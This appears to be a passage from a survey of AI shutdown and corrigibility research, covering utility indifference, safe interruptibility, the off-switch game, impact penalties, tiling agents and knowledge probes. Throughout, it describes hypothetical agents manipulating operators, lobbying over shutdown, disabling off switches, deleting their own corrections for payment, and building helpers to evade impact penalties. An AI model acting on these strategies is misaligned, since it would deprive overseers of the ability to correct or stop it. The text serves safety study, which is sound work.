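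One condition of the proof is that the world must behave the same way whichever reward function the agent is running. Without this condition, the agent can gain from what the paper calls virtual self-sabotage. It builds a device that reads its processor and slows electric car production if it finds the pure shutdown function there. The device never goes off after a real press, because the agent still runs its combined function. But it does go off in the calculation of V_S, which assumes an agent with only the shutdown function. This lowers V_S, and because the formula subtracts V_S, the compensating reward rises. The agent then lobbies for an early press to collect that reward sooner. Arbital had traced a failure of the older offset to the same minus sign.

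A revised formula in the paper's appendix closes this loophole, but it still requires the agent's reward function to remain intact whatever the world contains. In one simulation, a visitor offers an agent with the original formula free petrol cars to delete its own correction, and the agent refuses an offer of four cars but accepts six.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes a harder case. People can send the agent new goals through a terminal, and if the factory goes on making petrol cars after an update, they attack it and destroy the petrol equipment. The agent always obeys updates, so the attack never happens, but it still affects the payment because V_N describes an imagined future in which the agent ignores the update. Delaying the real update also delays the imagined attack. The agent lobbied when one round of lobbying delayed the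 update by 0.4 to 0.8 of a step, but not when the delay was 0.3 of a step or less, or a full step or more.

Holtman proves that this agent is indifferent to who or what controls the future signals from the terminal, even while the agent is lobbying. The condition applies only to the digital copies of those signals inside the agent's processor, not to the physical terminal, which the agent may want for spare parts. The design therefore meets the stated condition but leaves the people who wanted it exposed to manipulation. Holtman accepts this limitation because the signals are easy to supply, whereas nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation.

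### Learning to ignore interruptions

The agents discussed so far know how their world works. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn this from its rewards, and it may learn about its operators' interventions along the way. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting them, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its operators never meant the interruptions to be part of the task.

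In this model, an interruption makes the agent temporarily follow a different policy, or rule for choosing actions. Let I, a number from 0 to 1, be the strength of the case for interrupting the agent, given what has happened so far. The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ · I and its own policy, π, otherwise. The cap θ starts below 1 so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1 over time.

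Orseau and Armstrong call π safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, there is some such schedule for θ under which

V(best policy without interruptions) − V(π) → 0

as time goes on. Both values start from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches, and both assume no further interruptions. In the long run, then, the agent must choose as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. A weaker version requires this only on average over time.

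An agent that maximizes the reward it will actually receive can fail this test. In a small example from the paper, one route gives a reward of 1 per step but leads to a place where an operator may force the agent into an action worth 0. The other gives 0.9 per step and never leads there. A reward counts half as much for each step it is delayed. Without interruptions, the first route is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, it is worth less than 1.75, while the second is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so the agent takes the second route, where the operator can't interrupt it.

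Whether a learning agent behaves like this depends on how it updates its estimates. Write Q(s, a) for its estimate of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the agent moves this estimate towards a target, where r is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, and s′ is the state it has reached:

Q-learning: r + γ · (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

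Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ it actually takes next

As an invented example, suppose the reward r is 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and in the next state carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses a target of 0.9 · 10 = 9 even if an operator then stops the agent. Sarsa uses 9 if the agent carries on and 0 if the operator stops it. If the operator stops it half the time, Sarsa's estimate settles around 4.5, and the agent will prefer another route worth 6. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though a simple change makes it so.

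The result does not cover protecting the button. Orseau and Armstrong point out that θ and I describe what happens once somebody has pressed it, not whether anybody will. A fully trained Q-learner has no reason to avoid interruptions, but also no reason to repair a broken button. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operators have written a correct reward function. Soares and colleagues wanted a button because U_N might contain mistakes, so the two problems overlap less than the shared vocabulary suggests. The proof for Q-learning covers only a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage.

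*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to any arrangement that changes an agent's actions before they take effect. Agents that satisfy the equations behind Q-learning ignore all such changes. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, give an agent an incentive to reach states where its actions are changed less often, for instance by disabling an off switch, and an incentive to shape its policy to avoid such changes, for instance by appearing harmless to an overseer. Ordinary Sarsa creates only the first incentive.

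Earlier researchers had guessed that how an algorithm responds to overrides depends on whether it learns from the actions its own policy chooses, as Sarsa does, or can learn about a different policy, as Q-learning does. Langlois and Everitt show that this is wrong, because a version of Sarsa that draws the next action from its own policy, instead of using the one the operator imposed, ends up behaving like Q-learning. A developer therefore has to check the particular update rule. Ignoring overrides also has a drawback, since an agent that disregards every change to its actions will not learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

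### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game of 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave the robot an incentive to seek human input. The robot doesn't know how much a person would value some action. It can take the action, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person approve it or switch the robot off. If the person always judges correctly, the robot expects deferring to be at least as good as either alternative, because the person will block the action only when it is bad.

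Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · (−10) = 2.

Suppose that the person errs at rate q, whether the action is good or bad. They approve a good action with probability 1 − q and a bad one with probability q. Switching off is worth 0, so deferring is worth

0.6 · (1 − q) · 10 + 0.4 · q · (−10) = 6 − 10q.

If the person judging the robot's action errs with probability q, deferring to them is worth 6 − 10q. The robot defers unless this is less than 2, the value of acting without asking, which happens when q exceeds 0.4. Deferring is worth 6 if the person never errs and 4 if they err a fifth of the time, so the robot defers in both cases. If they err half the time, deferring is worth only 1, and the robot acts without asking.

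More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10q. The robot defers only if q, the person's error rate, is less than 1 − p, the probability it assigns to the action being bad. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the lower the person's error rate must be for it to defer.

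This would be reasonable if the robot's confidence were always justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey's reply to this line of work, examines what happens if it isn't. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the game. A robot in this framework needs a prior, a set of starting probabilities, which programmers can get wrong.

In the example, suppose the true probability of a good action is still 0.6, but a programming error makes the robot believe it is 0.95. Deferring to a person who errs one time in ten would raise the value of the decision from 2 to 5. But the robot calculates 9 for acting and 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 for deferring, so it overrules the person. Operators most need an off switch when the robot is mistaken about what they want, but the off-switch game's guarantee depends on the robot not being badly mistaken.

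An example in *Human Control* shows that a wrong belief about people can do the same damage. A person prefers one of three options and will say which. Manipulating the person earns a small bonus, and the robot believes that manipulation shifts the answer by one place. So it manipulates the person, hears the answer, and shifts it back. If the person answers truthfully despite the manipulation, the robot picks a wrong option every time, and the person's expected utility is −2/3. Asking honestly and following the answer would have given 2/3, and shutting down would have given 0.

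### Obedience, vigilance and caution

These cases suggest that an agent can respond properly to a shutdown button and still leave people without control. *Human Control* tries to identify what else is needed. Its running example is a chatbot whose goal is to keep people talking to it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that nobody wants to leave, or open a new window after somebody closes the old one.

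The paper defines "shutdown instructability" by three conditions:

- Obedience means that the agent, along with any subagents, would shut down if the person requested it.
- Vigilance means that the person does request shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would be better off without the agent.
- Caution means that shutting down would not leave the person worse off than a neutral baseline.

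Under the first two conditions alone, an agent could make itself so indispensable that switching it off would be a disaster, and then even an attentive person would let it run. The third condition rules this out. Together, the three conditions guarantee that the person's expected utility is at least neutral.

For utility indifference, the paper proves a weak guarantee that requires obedience only in situations that actually arise. The proof assumes that people can still shut down the agent and its subagents, that an indifferent agent leaves the person vigilant, that every instruction has some chance of being given, and that shutdown never harms the person. The assumptions about subagents and vigilance include much of what people wanted a solution to provide.

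The paper then describes a case where the assumption about vigilance fails. An operator wants the AI shut down half the time. Without manipulation, they always ask for a shutdown when they want one, but after manipulation they sometimes fail to ask. Manipulation also adds a little to the AI's normal reward. An agent with the indifference formula manipulates the operator for that reward and then obeys whatever they say. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, whereas an immediate shutdown would have given 0. The formula removes the agent's incentive to change the chance of a shutdown request, but it doesn't stop the agent from changing that chance as a side effect of seeking the extra reward.

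Causal indifference, a variant from 2016, improves on this in one respect. The agent plans for two imagined worlds, one where a shutdown request arrives from outside and one where it doesn't, and ignores its own influence on which occurs. Because it expects to be judged in both worlds, it keeps itself able to shut down and avoids creating unstoppable subagents. In the operator example, though, it still manipulates as the other agent does.

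*Human Control* also proposes an algorithm, which maximizes reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. If some policy satisfies all three, it follows directly from the definition that the algorithm produces an instructable agent. But vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. Designers who could write that function down could build an agent to maximize it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. The paper acknowledges this and presents the definition as a target for more practical methods, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans.

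Even the full definition permits some manipulation. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person need not ask it to stop as long as that person is better off on balance.

### An agent that wants to be shut down

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is its own shutdown. They deliberately drop the third desideratum, which forbids giving the agent an incentive to cause its shutdown button to be pressed. Designers get useful work from the agent by keeping shutdown out of its reach until it has finished a task.

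The attraction is that an agent that wants to shut down will do so if it escapes its designers' restrictions, whereas one that wants to make paperclips will go on to make them. If the agent shuts down unexpectedly, the designers learn that it has become more capable than they thought.

Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might harm people until they press the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people can simply press it, after which the agent is no longer a threat. This works if the agent threatens harm before causing it and people can respond in time. It works less well if causing harm is the quickest way to get the button pressed, or if the agent cares about staying off and acts to prevent anyone from restarting it. The designers still have to define "shutdown" so that the agent has no reason to take such steps.

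### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley's work begins with why ordinary agents resist shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* (2024) proves three theorems showing that agents that satisfy some harmless-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. One result is that the more weight an agent gives to the future, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button.

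Thornley proposes giving up completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between tea and coffee, adding a penny to the coffee should make you prefer it, but someone who can't rank two careers may still be unable to rank them after a penny is added to one. Thornley wants an agent to lack a preference in this second sense between any two lives of different length, while keeping its preferences between lives of the same length.

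Suppose an agent collects coins and may be shut down early or late. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, it will have 3 coins after an early shutdown and 10 after a late one. It can pay one coin to block the button, which makes a late shutdown much more likely but leaves it with 2 coins or 9. An ordinary coin maximizer would pay. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. Blocking leaves it with one coin fewer in both cases, so it leaves the button alone, however much blocking would change the odds of a late shutdown. Thornley calls this principle timestep dominance.

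The principle depends on resistance leaving the agent worse off at every length of life. Thornley argues that in practice it always will, if only because it takes a little time or effort. That is plausible for blocking a button, but the principle doesn't settle whether to take an action that helps at one length and hurts at another. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 or 0 before any shutdown, and the agent can build an arm that shuts it down early whenever it loses the toss. With the arm, the agent gets 10 if shutdown comes late and 0 if it comes early. Without the arm, if shutdown is unrelated to the toss, it gets an average of 5 in each case. Neither option dominates the other, so the agent is free to build the arm unless a further rule excludes it.

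Critics have also asked whether such preferences would last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences can often do better by committing in advance to choices that fill the gaps, and would end up behaving as though its preferences were complete. Sami Petersen replied the same year with a rule for sequential choices that protects such an agent from sure losses while its preferences stay incomplete. This doesn't show that training will produce an agent that follows the rule.

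*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024) provides some experimental evidence on training. Thornley and co-authors trained simple agents in small grid worlds, with a reward that shrinks if an agent keeps choosing the same length of life. The agents learned to vary the length roughly at random, and still collected coins effectively within each length. This is encouraging, but a grid world offers few ways to interfere with a shutdown, and random choice there is only indirect evidence that a more capable agent would refuse to give anything up for a longer life.

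### A claim of provable corrigibility

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), which makes the most ambitious claim of the group, replaces the single utility function with five, for deference to people, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. The agent adds them up with weights so far apart that a higher-ranked function always outweighs the lower-ranked ones. For example, if the task can add at most 1 to the total and disobedience always subtracts 100, no success at the task can make up for disobedience.

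This avoids the failure in Theorem 6 of Soares and colleagues, because no correction term cancels the penalty. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the human and the agent observe different things. A further theorem covers interactions with many steps and agents that create other agents. It bounds the probability of a safety violation when each function is learned with some error and planning is slightly worse than optimal.

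The bound depends on measures of deference and truthfulness that someone has to supply, and the learned versions must remain accurate in the situations the agent brings about. Goodhart's law applies to these measures too, since a measure with a small average error can still be badly wrong in the extreme cases that a hard search finds. The proof also assumes that the five functions describe safe conduct. If the deference function rewards waiting for approval but misses some way of influencing the person who gives it, the agent can satisfy the theorem and still manipulate that person.

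Strict ranking also raises a problem that worried Soares and colleagues, that an agent might preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs". An agent that ranks access to its switch above its task and above low impact could keep devoting resources to the switch, unless the function for access stops rewarding further precautions. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, although certification remains possible for a fixed, finite number of steps.

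### Conditions and gaps

| Proposal | Condition met | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation at the moment of the press (2019) | A press leaves the agent's expected reward unchanged, and the agent then follows its new goals | Tampering must be costly, and the agent must keep its reward function; stoppable subagents are partly an assumption |
| Terminal for updating goals (2020) | Indifference to who or what controls the future signals | The agent may still lobby people or dismantle the terminal |
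| Safe interruptibility (2016) | In the long run, the agent chooses as well as if interruptions had stopped | Assumes a correct reward function and says nothing about protecting the button |
| Off-switch game (2016) | The robot defers if it is uncertain and the person rarely errs | A badly wrong prior removes the reason to defer |
| Obedience, vigilance and caution (2023) | The person's expected utility is at least neutral | Two of the conditions refer to the person's true utility function |
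| Shutdown-seeking AI (2024) | An agent that escapes its restrictions shuts itself down | The agent may harm people to get a press, or try to prevent a restart |
| Incomplete preferences (2024) | The agent will not pay to change when it shuts down if the payment hurts at every length of life | No verdict when an action helps at one length and hurts at another; evidence from training comes from small grid worlds |
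| Five ranked utility functions (2025) | Exact corrigibility in one game, and a bounded chance of violations over many steps | Depends on accurate measures of deference and truthfulness |

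## Conditions an agent can meet by handing the task to another agent

An agent with the utility indifference formula will build machines that nobody can stop if this helps its work even slightly. Agents can also use a second agent to get around other conditions. An agent required to keep its own abilities constant may build a helper with much greater ones. If the goal is that somebody eventually presses a button, every agent in an endless line may leave this to the next, so nobody ever presses it. Researchers found the helper problem while working on side effects, and the button problem while asking how an AI system could trust its successors.

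### Penalties for side effects

An agent that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way if its reward function doesn't mention vases. Designers can't list everything worth preserving, so some researchers add a general penalty for changing the world more than the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

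task reward − β · d(s; s′)

where s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, because the detour costs little. It still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn that reward in any other way. A strict ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette too.

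Their measure d, called relative reachability, depends on which states the agent can still get to. Let R(x; y) be the expected value of γ^N under the best policy for getting from state x to state y, where N is the number of steps this takes and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Then

d(s; s′) = (1 / number of states) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

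where the sum runs over every state y. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. A broken vase puts every state with a whole vase out of reach, and a hundred broken vases put more states out of reach than one. A cruder measure, which depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty in both cases.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachability with the ability to earn rewards, in a method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). They assume that the designers may have written the wrong reward function and will want to correct it later. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many different goals will probably keep its ability to pursue the right one. Their penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

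Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent could collect under an auxiliary reward function *i* if it took *a* and then did its best. The agent maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅). Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 4 and 8 if it takes some action. The penalty is 6 + 2 = 8 and the scale is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the action costs 0.25.

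Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary functions at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in a small grid world. Their penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent that expects its operators to switch it off from hiding in the factory. Hiding would leave the agent better able to pursue every auxiliary goal than shutdown would.

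### The vase on the conveyor belt

Both methods need a baseline, and researchers have compared three:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Bad incentive it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | To stop other people and natural processes from changing anything |
| Inaction | The world as it would be now if the agent had never acted | To undo its own good work |
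| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | To ignore harm that doing nothing would also cause |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the first with a grid-world sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state. Agents with a starting-state baseline and either of the two measures above took the dish off the belt, although they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it.

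The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their second grid world, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the world differs from the baseline for as long as the rescued vase stays intact. Suppose the agent is penalized 1 per step for this difference, and an episode lasts 20 steps. An agent that rescues the vase on the first step and leaves it safe gets 50 − 20 = 30. If it instead collects the reward and puts the vase back, so that the vase breaks and the difference ends after five steps, it gets 50 − 5 = 45.

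With this baseline and discounted relative reachability, the trained agent put the vase back. A version without discounting avoided the problem because it penalized only irreversible losses, and taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, removes the reward for offsetting more generally. It compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. If the penalty is 5, the net reward for the rescue is 45. Afterward, doing nothing leaves the vase safe and incurs no penalty, while putting it back would incur another penalty and reduce the total reward. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues combined with this baseline performed well in the vase world.

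A single-step comparison misses delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has not yet broken it, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which a model predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for several steps. This prediction is compared with what would happen if the agent did nothing throughout.

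Turner and colleagues encountered this problem with an off switch. Their simplest agent would be shut down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary function rewards staying on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1, since the formula measures what the agent could still do after waiting. A comparison with actual shutdown would have made the penalty 250.

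Even with rollouts, doing nothing may be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where it would crash if it did nothing. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### A helper that the penalty does not measure

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact measures himself, showed in 2020 that an agent could escape impact penalties by building another agent. His post *Appendix* describes a robot in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. The robot earns a reward when a robot presses the button. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and any robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

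To discourage this, the designers add an auxiliary reward for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, so it could be on the red button in three turns. With a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the robot moves one step closer to a teleporter, this rises to 0.81, and the robot is penalized for the difference of 0.081. If it moves one step further away, its attainable utility falls to about 0.656, and it is penalized again. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags along the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and presses the blue button without becoming powerful, so up to this point the method works as intended.

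Now suppose the robot can build a helper from spare parts nearby, without moving closer to or further from a teleporter. Its own quickest route to the red button stays the same, so the penalty stays at zero. When the helper is ready, the robot does nothing for the rest of the episode. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing is already in the baseline state, so the penalty is still zero. Meanwhile, the helper walks to the teleporter and takes it to the blue button.

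If the helper takes five turns to build and three more to reach the button, the reward is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If the robot walked there itself in 30 turns, the reward would be worth only about 0.04, so the robot builds the helper. Requiring the robot to press the button in person would not help much, because the helper could first disable the robot and then carry it to the button.

Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that whether an agent can evade an impact measure by using a helper depends on both the measure and the baseline. Armstrong calls a measure indexical if it refers to a particular agent, as attainable utility does when it measures what a specific robot could achieve. His older measure, "twenty billion questions", tracks the expected values of a huge number of facts about the world without referring to any agent. Under the stepwise baseline,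 a helper lets the original agent evade either kind of measure, since that agent can then do nothing forever. Under the inaction baseline, a helper doesn't let it evade twenty billion questions, which counts changes in the world regardless of who causes them.

Armstrong found that under attainable utility preservation (AUP) with the inaction baseline, a helper lets the agent escape the limit on gaining power but not the limit on losing it. For example, an agent that gives away its own legs loses abilities unless it can order the helper to act for it. This difference matters because relative reachability mainly protects options, while AUP was also supposed to stop an agent from accumulating power.

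### Replies and repairs

One commenter on Armstrong's post objected that nobody should use the stepwise baseline without rollouts, since it then misses all delayed effects, whether or not there is a helper. With rollouts, the penalty for building the helper includes whatever the helper would do while the original agent did nothing. Without having to define what a helper is, the designers could also choose auxiliary rewards that almost any helper would affect, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the helper was built.

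Armstrong replied that rollouts do restrict the helper, but less than the penalty restricts the original robot. The helper must now avoid pressing the red button, but it can still acquire the power to teleport, because the formula measures only the original robot's potential. The penalty therefore restricts certain uses of the helper's powers, not which powers it acquires. Even if building a helper incurs some penalty, the agent will build one if that penalty is smaller than the penalty for other ways of doing the task, and a capable agent could design the helper to keep it small.

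Another fix replaces the auxiliary rewards with the task reward itself. The agent would then be penalized for becoming better able to achieve its own goal, so the penalty should apply to building a powerful helper that works for that goal. But the agent can avoid the penalty by programming the helper to start work on the same turn whether or not the agent pauses once while building it. Suppose the helper takes N turns to build. If the agent finishes on time, the helper holds the agent back for one turn and then starts work. If the agent finishes one turn late, the helper starts at once. Work begins on turn N + 1 in both cases. At each turn during construction, building and pausing therefore have the same expected value for the task, and the agent is not penalized for continuing to build.

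The helper is one example of a wider problem. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own options. In one of Armstrong's variants, a robot that can stop itself from turning corners may walk straight past a forbidden button, because it can no longer reach the button.

Also measuring the helper's abilities would require a definition of a helper. Armstrong points out that the helper need not be a robot with choices. It could be a boulder that rolls into the blue button, and it makes little sense to ask how well a boulder could have pursued some other goal. A penalty that covered everyone's abilities would avoid the need for a definition, but it would also give the agent a reason to prevent people from becoming more capable.

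The other agent can also be a human. A commenter on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* noted that an agent has an incentive to work through humans if it isn't penalised for their reactions to its behaviour. The commenter suspected a trade-off in which the stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but allows this manipulation, while the simple inaction baseline prevents the manipulation but allows offsetting.

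A reply to Armstrong's first example called the gap between measured and actual power the main remaining open challenge in impact measurement. Researchers still build on AUP. Nayebi uses a belief-based version for the low-impact part of the five-part corrigible agent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during operation to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Adjusting λ can correct a penalty that is too weak, but in Armstrong's corridor the penalty is zero for any value of λ. For the penalty to be nonzero, a scoring function would have to reflect what the helper does.

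### Approving a successor

The second case begins with an agent that is supposed to be careful about what it builds. An AI system that improves itself will write a successor, which may write another. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a 2013 paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals. They called these "tiling" agents, after the repeating pattern. The problem is to design an agent that will approve, for good reasons, a successor that reasons as it does.

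Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's proofs one by one, because the successor hasn't found them yet and may be better at finding them. What it needs is a general principle, for every statement φ:

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that T can't prove this principle for every φ unless T is useless because it proves every statement, including 0 = 1. The theorem states that, for any T that includes ordinary arithmetic, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ. Let φ be "it is safe to open the valve". If the agent can prove that the valve is safe to open whenever its successor proves it is, then the agent can already prove that the valve is safe to open, without any information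 about the valve.

*Tiling agents*, a LessWrong entry, uses the term "Löbian obstacle" for the problem that an agent may have excellent reasons to trust its successor but can't justify that trust with a proof in the system they share. One way to avoid the obstacle is to give the successor weaker axioms, which the agent's stronger system can prove sound. Each later successor then needs still weaker axioms. A designer who wants a hundred generations has to start with axioms a hundred levels up, and the last agent can't approve any successor by this method.

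### The button nobody presses

In an infinite series of systems, T0, T1, T2 and so on, where each proves that the next is sound, no agent runs out of successors to trust. This meets the tiling condition as stated, but the trust is misplaced.

Imagine one agent for each time step. They share a goal worth 1 if somebody ever presses a certain button, however late, and 0 if nobody does. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that somebody will press it later anyway. The first agent can reason as follows:

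1. The second agent will either press the button or prove that a later agent will.
2. Whatever the second agent proves is true, because its system is sound.
3. Somebody will therefore press the button after the first step.
4. The first agent can leave the button alone and still get 1.

The second agent reasons the same way about the third, and so on. In the resulting procrastination paradox, every agent has a proof that the button will be pressed, but none of them presses it.

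Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Armstrong that explains what goes wrong. If each system in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, and proves the next one sound, then all the systems have only nonstandard models. A model is a collection of objects for which the axioms hold. A nonstandard model contains the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra "numbers" larger than all of them. In such a model, "there is a step at which somebody presses the button" can be true because the step is one of the extra numbers, which no real agent ever reaches.

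The systems may therefore be consistent and still be wrong about the button. If the designers check only that each agent has a valid proof from its axioms, they will not find the error.

### What it takes to get a press

A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* argues that the fault is a recursion with no base case. Each step of the reasoning leaves pressing the button to a later agent, and no step shows that this ever stops. The commenter proposes an ordering of successors that can't descend for ever. For example, the first agent could have the number 10, and each successor would need a smaller whole number. Agent 0 can't leave the button to a successor, so it presses it if no earlier agent has. This works in a finite universe, or if the first agent builds such an ordering into its successors.

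The commenter wasn't sure why the paradox showed a problem that needed solving. There may not be one if the button has a deadline. But the researchers wanted agents that could keep approving successors indefinitely, and a countdown prevents that.

Discounting also works, because it makes a later press worth less. If a press is worth 1 now and 0.9 at the next step, an agent that waits can get at most 0.9, so it presses now. This may be harmless for a button, but the same discount applies to everything else the agent values. Designers who want an agent to care about a civilization's survival in the distant future may not accept a rule that gives that future almost no weight.

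Another option is to keep part of the system fixed. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, doubted that the first powerful systems need to overcome the Löbian obstacle. A learning algorithm that never rewrites itself might still produce a very capable AI, and its good behaviour might be easier to prove, but the fixed part can't improve.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that self-modifying programs should have to attach a proof to each modification, and that recent progress in verification and language models makes this more practical. This requirement lets people prove properties of the whole system even as it changes. It should work well while the proof checker stays the same. To replace the checker with one that accepts more proofs, the system has to establish that the new checker is sound, and the Löbian obstacle may return.

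Demski's *Understanding Trust* considers agents that maximize expected utility instead of acting only on proofs. It sketches basic tiling results for these agents under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. The paper also broadens the purpose, so that an agent should have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by rewriting itself or by influencing the people who maintain it.

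### Whose abilities, and how much later

The AUP penalty applies to one named agent. Written out, the condition is roughly:

for every step t, agent A's abilities after its action ≈ agent A's abilities if it had done nothing.

The condition doesn't cover the helper because it refers only to the agent A. The stepwise baseline adds a second loophole because it starts a new comparison at each step t. Once the agent has finished building the helper, it can satisfy every later comparison by doing nothing.

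In the procrastination paradox, the condition already covers every agent, and the opening is in the word "later":

for every step t, agent t can prove that there is a later step n at which somebody presses the button.

Each agent may choose its own n, so the agents can put off pressing the button forever. The designers can prevent this by fixing a single N at the start and requiring a press by step N. The condition also requires only that each agent prove its claim. If every claim were true, some agent would press the button, but in these systems a proof doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

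The button is easier to repair, since adding a deadline requires one extra number and the drawback is clear. Replacing "agent A" with "any agent" would require a way to distinguish a helper from a boulder, and a reason to restrict helpers but not people.

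## Probes that look for beliefs and find other features

The conditions in the earlier sections restrict how an agent behaves, but a problem statement can also describe something to look for inside a network. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a language model believes without relying on its output or on human labels. They wrote a loss function for this purpose and used it to train probes, which answered many questions correctly. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible value of this loss with answers chosen by tossing a coin.

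### Activations and probes

A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. The activations for the last word can carry information about everything before it, so researchers often use those.

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

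p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for a text x, θ is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so 0 becomes 0.5, 3 becomes about 0.95 and −3 becomes about 0.05. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probability depends on how far the text's activations lie along it.

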